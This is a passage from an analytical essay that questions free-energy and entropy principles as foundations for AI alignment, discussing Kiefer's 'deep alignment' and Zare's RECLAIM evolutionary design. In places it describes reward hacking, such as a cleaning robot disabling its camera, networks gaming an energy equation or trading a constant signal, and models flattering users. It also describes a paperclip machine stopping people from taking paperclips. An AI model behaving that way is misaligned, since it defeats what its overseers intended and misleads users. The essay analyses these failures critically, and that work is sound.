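Evidence since 2023 suggests that this prediction is wrong. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger language models predicted reading times better only up to a certain size. Models above that size predicted text better but reading times worse, and later studies found the same pattern in other data. Cotterell mentions one group that attributes the decline to researchers using only the models' final layers. He answers that the assumption would still fail if this were true, because it concerns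 how closely a model matches the text.

Some researchers have responded by training the language model on the reading times themselves. Cotterell finds this unsatisfying and uses two episodes in astronomy to explain why. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, worked out where it should be and found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's deviations, but nobody ever found it. Newton's F = ma would also be unfalsifiable if "force" meant whatever made the equation true. Physicists avoid this by specifying forces separately, for example with the law of gravitation, and testing them on motions they didn't use to choose the law. A language model retrained after every failure doesn't face such a test.

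In practice, retraining can't yet make a model fit every result. One group retrained language models to reproduce how much misleading sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", slow readers down, but the models still didn't reproduce some effects of memory. Cotterell considers this a limit of present methods, since his proof guarantees that a suitable model exists.

Cotterell would repair the theory by deriving the language model from facts about readers that don't come from their reading times. Richard Futrell and colleagues, for example, calculate surprisal for a reader who has forgotten some of the earlier words. If researchers measure forgetting in other tasks, they can't adjust it to fit the reading data. Michael Hahn and colleagues used a version of this idea to make detailed predictions about clauses nested inside other clauses, and three experiments confirmed them. Cotterell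 calls this grounding partial because the rest of the model was GPT-2, which nobody had chosen as a realistic model of a reader. He also warns against explaining failures by saying that readers are rational within limits, because unless researchers specify the limits in advance, they can adjust them to explain any failure, as they could with the language model.

The same repair would work for models based on the free energy principle, with the generative model in place of the language model. Researchers might work out an animal's expectations from its history and senses, then predict its choices in a new setting.

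### Rival principles from physics

Even if someone found a variational law that governs minds, physics gives no reason to expect that it would minimise a load. Physicists have proposed several principles about what systems minimise or maximise, and some point in opposite directions. A person with a full can of petrol would leave it alone if they were minimising their energy use.

In 2010 Arto Annila and Stanley Salthe argued that evolution favours whatever consumes thermodynamic free energy in the least time. By that standard, a person with petrol should burn it now. Annila treats least effort, Friston's principle and utility maximisation as cases of this law, although a person who saves effort often consumes free energy more slowly.

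The principle also has trouble with ordinary examples. A cow takes weeks to eat a haystack that a fire would consume in an hour. Annila attributes apparent exceptions to forces we have overlooked. That may be right about the haystack, which won't burn without a spark. But unless someone lists the forces beforehand, the same answer can explain away any exception.

The principle of maximum entropy production also tells the person to burn the petrol. It holds that some systems settle into the state that produces entropy fastest. In 1975 Garth Paltridge used this idea to estimate how much heat the atmosphere and oceans carry from the tropics to the poles. Suppose the tropics would be at 300 kelvin and the poles at 250 if no heat flowed, and each unit of flow cools the tropics by 1 kelvin and warms the poles by 1. If the flow is q, the rate of entropy production is

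q × (1/T_poles − 1/T_tropics).

Entropy production is zero when no heat flows, and also at a flow of 25, because both regions are then at 275 kelvin. It peaks at a flow of about 12.5, which leaves the tropics about 25 kelvin warmer than the poles. Paltridge's estimates came fairly close to the real climate, but physicists still disagree about when the principle applies and why.

Ilya Prigogine had already proved nearly the reverse for systems close to equilibrium. If their surroundings are held fixed and flows are proportional to the forces driving them, the steady state produces the least entropy. The two results don't contradict each other because they apply under different conditions, but someone could cite physics to justify either saving energy or using it.

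Moreno-Bote and colleagues have proposed the principle of maximum occupancy, which applies directly to behaviour. *On the possibility of deep alignment* explains that agents following this principle try to maximise the entropy of their future paths of actions and states. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to one possible path and the right branch leads to four. Entropy is highest when all five paths are equally likely, so the agent should go right 80% of the time. The entropy is then ln 5, or 1.61 nats, compared with 1.39 if it always goes right. Such an agent would probably save the petrol, since a full can makes more journeys possible. It also has a reason to stay alive, because a dead agent has no further choices. But it doesn't try to minimise its effort or uncertainty.

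Maximising entropy can even be the same calculation as minimising free energy. Kearney argues that active inference is the mathematical counterpart of maximising entropy under constraints, at least for a standard kind of noisy motion. In the simplest case, a model gives four states equal probability, and the free energy of a distribution q over them is

F = ln 4 − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q. F is lowest when the entropy is highest, so the system should spread itself evenly over the four states. If the model instead gives one state a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, minimising F means spending almost all its time in the favoured state. The instruction to minimise free energy is the same in both cases, but the model makes one system a wanderer and the other a creature of habit.

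### From a law to a recommendation

It makes no sense to advise anyone to follow a law that nothing can break. A doctor can advise a patient to exercise, but not to obey the law of gravity. If all AI systems minimise free energy whatever their engineers do, telling engineers to build systems that minimise free energy gives them no guidance.

A principle that fits every system also can't help anyone choose between objectives. Suppose engineers train one model to give accurate medical answers and another to tell patients what they want to hear. If the free energy principle covers all trained systems, it covers both equally. The reason to prefer the first is that false medical answers can hurt people.

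Even a law that systems could break would not establish how they should behave. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Walkers tend to save energy, but it doesn't follow that they should, and someone training for a race may have a good reason not to. A recommendation also requires a goal or a value, such as arriving rested or getting fitter.

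### Entropy as a source of values

In *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), Alex Kiefer tries to find the source of value in physics. He worries that an AI system might behave well in training without having any values of its own, so that nobody could rely on its behaviour elsewhere. "Deep" alignment would require the right kind of motivation as well as the right behaviour.

Kiefer argues that motivation in living things comes from maximising entropy under constraints. The constraints, such as an animal's anatomy and habits, hold its knowledge and particular goals, while entropy supplies the drive to move, explore and change. Ordinary computers work by suppressing random fluctuations in their circuits, so he thinks programs on them have no drive of their own. He therefore expects such programs to hack their rewards, like a cleaning robot that turns off its camera so it never registers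 a mess. He concludes that real agency requires hardware in which physical noise directly carries the system's uncertainty.

Kiefer acknowledges that his definition of life and agency "seems to rule nothing out", because every physical system fluctuates at a small enough scale. His hardware requirement narrows the account by excluding programs on ordinary computers. But this requirement comes from his view of agency rather than from thermodynamics, whose laws a digital chip obeys as fully as a brain does.

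It is also unclear whether the hardware would make a system safer. Suppose two machines run a program that gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. One machine uses an algorithm to make the random choices, and the other uses thermal noise. Users would see the same pattern of answers from both, including the same proportion of harmful ones. Kiefer could reply that only the second machine is a step towards real motivation, but this wouldn't help users decide which machine to trust.

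The example of reward hacking doesn't favour living hardware as clearly as Kiefer suggests. He says that the drive to increase entropy rules out short-sighted reward hacking "as a rule", but he also mentions that people can become addicted to drugs and to electrical stimulation of the brain. He calls these cases pathological, which is fair, but they occur in the kind of agent that his theory says should resist them.

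Kiefer's link between entropy and goodness relies on the philosopher G. E. Moore's argument that even a complete factual description of a situation leaves open whether the situation is good. Kiefer points out that entropy measures what a description leaves open, and suggests that it is therefore well suited to be the basis of value. But the two kinds of openness are different. If we learned the exact position and speed of every molecule in a room, we would have no uncertainty left about the molecules, but Moore's question about whether the events in the room were good would still be open.

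Kiefer accepts that, on his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He doesn't think this refutes the account, and says that agreement on particular goals also depends on such things as culture, learning and comparable scales of agency. He treats particular values as constraints too. Kind and cruel agents share the drive towards entropy, so only their constraints could distinguish them in his theory. He recommends an agent that can reflect and doesn't cling to any one goal. Such an agent may be appealing, but Kiefer has to draw on Aristotle, Kant and Buddhism to explain why its character is good.

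### An ecology instead of a reward

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes to do without reward. He argues that AI systems give false answers, flatter users and hack rewards because they are trained to raise scores that only approximate what people want. In his proposed system, RECLAIM, small neural networks would occupy a grid and take in streams of data. A network would gain energy by predicting its next input, lose energy by computing, and disappear when its energy ran out. Successful networks would produce mutated copies of themselves.

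Zare says that the free energy principle is "not a goal or reward but a physical law". But he also says that the energy equation in RECLAIM is "stipulated by the researcher, not derived from first principles". At each step, a network's energy E changes by

αCV − βK − γ,

where V is the volume of data it processes, K is the amount of computing it does and γ is a fixed cost of staying alive. The researcher chooses α, β and γ. C rewards accurate predictions by small networks:

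C = (size of input / number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error).

Suppose each input has 20 values. Network A uses 10 active nodes and has an error of 0.1, so its C is 2 × 0.90, or 1.8. Network B uses 2 active nodes and has an error of 1, so its C is 10 × 0.37, or 3.7. If α and V are both 1 and γ is 2, A loses energy and eventually dies while B gains energy, even before we subtract the energy used for computing, which is probably higher for A. The free energy principle doesn't determine which formula Zare should use for C. If he had divided by the square root of the number of active nodes instead, C would be 5.7 for A and 5.2 for B, and the more accurate network would do better.

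Zare anticipates the objection that his equation is a fitness function under another name. He accepts that it determines which networks survive, but compares it to gravity rather than to a teacher marking an exam. Marks are a proxy for something else, such as understanding, and students can exploit the gap between the two. Zare says his equation isn't a proxy for anything, so networks have nothing to exploit.

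Zare's safeguards undermine this answer. He worries that networks might "game" the equation by copying their input, shrinking to almost nothing or memorising short patterns, and he adds rules to stop them. If survival were the only standard, a network that survived by memorising would be a success. These strategies count as cheating only because he wants the networks to develop intelligence. He also calls the ratio of input size to active nodes a "proxy" for compression.

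The rules also seem to permit a digital version of the dark room. Networks can feed on each other's outputs without taking energy from each other. Two neighbours could therefore exchange a constant signal, predict it perfectly with very few nodes, and gain energy without learning anything about the data streams. Zare could add another rule against this, but he would be correcting a gap between what the equation rewards and what he wants, as engineers do when a model hacks its reward.

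Zare hopes to create conditions in which harmful behaviour can't sustain itself. But his equation contains no term for harm, so a network that predicts well survives whether its outputs would help people or hurt them. If he added a penalty for harm, someone would have to decide how to measure harm, and the measure could be wrong in the same way a reward can be. Without human ratings, the ecology has one less cause of flattery. But if a company later chose which networks to release by how much users liked them, it would select for flattery again.

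Zare doesn't claim to guarantee safety, and he plans experiments to find out whether networks would evolve complex thought or only simple ways of surviving. He also makes predictions that could fail. For example, he expects most processing steps to use little energy and a smaller group to use much more, because networks would respond quickly to familiar data and use more energy on new data. A different result would be evidence against his design, but not against the free energy principle.

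### What can persist and what should

The best defence of both proposals is that facts about what can persist still matter to designers. A robot that uses 50 watts and carries a 500 watt-hour battery will stop after 10 hours. Engineers who want it to work all day must give it a way to recharge, whatever its job is. Such facts rule out some ways of reaching a goal, though they don't determine the goal itself.

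To be useful in the same way, a principle has to rule out some designs. The general form of the free energy principle doesn't, but more specific ideas inspired by it can. Kiefer discusses objectives modelled on the way bodies keep their temperature steady, and suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. A machine whose reward is the number of paperclips, n, always gains by making more, while one whose reward is −(n − 100)² gains nothing by making more than 100.

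That is a sensible reason to consider objectives with a limit, but it comes from the shape of the reward and doesn't depend on Friston's principle. A limit isn't a complete solution either, because a machine that wasn't certain it had exactly 100 paperclips could still raise its expected reward by counting them again, building better cameras or stopping people from taking any.

Leventov and plex list other possible advantages of active inference, such as beliefs that people can inspect more easily and a way to organise many agents into larger groups. Engineers can test the first by building both kinds of system and seeing which people understand better. A positive result would be a good reason to use active inference, even if the universal principle explained nothing.

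Persistence is also a poor substitute for a value, because harmful things can last. Judged by persistence alone, a computer worm that copies itself faster than administrators can delete it would rank above a medical program that erases patients' records after use and then shuts down as its designers intended.
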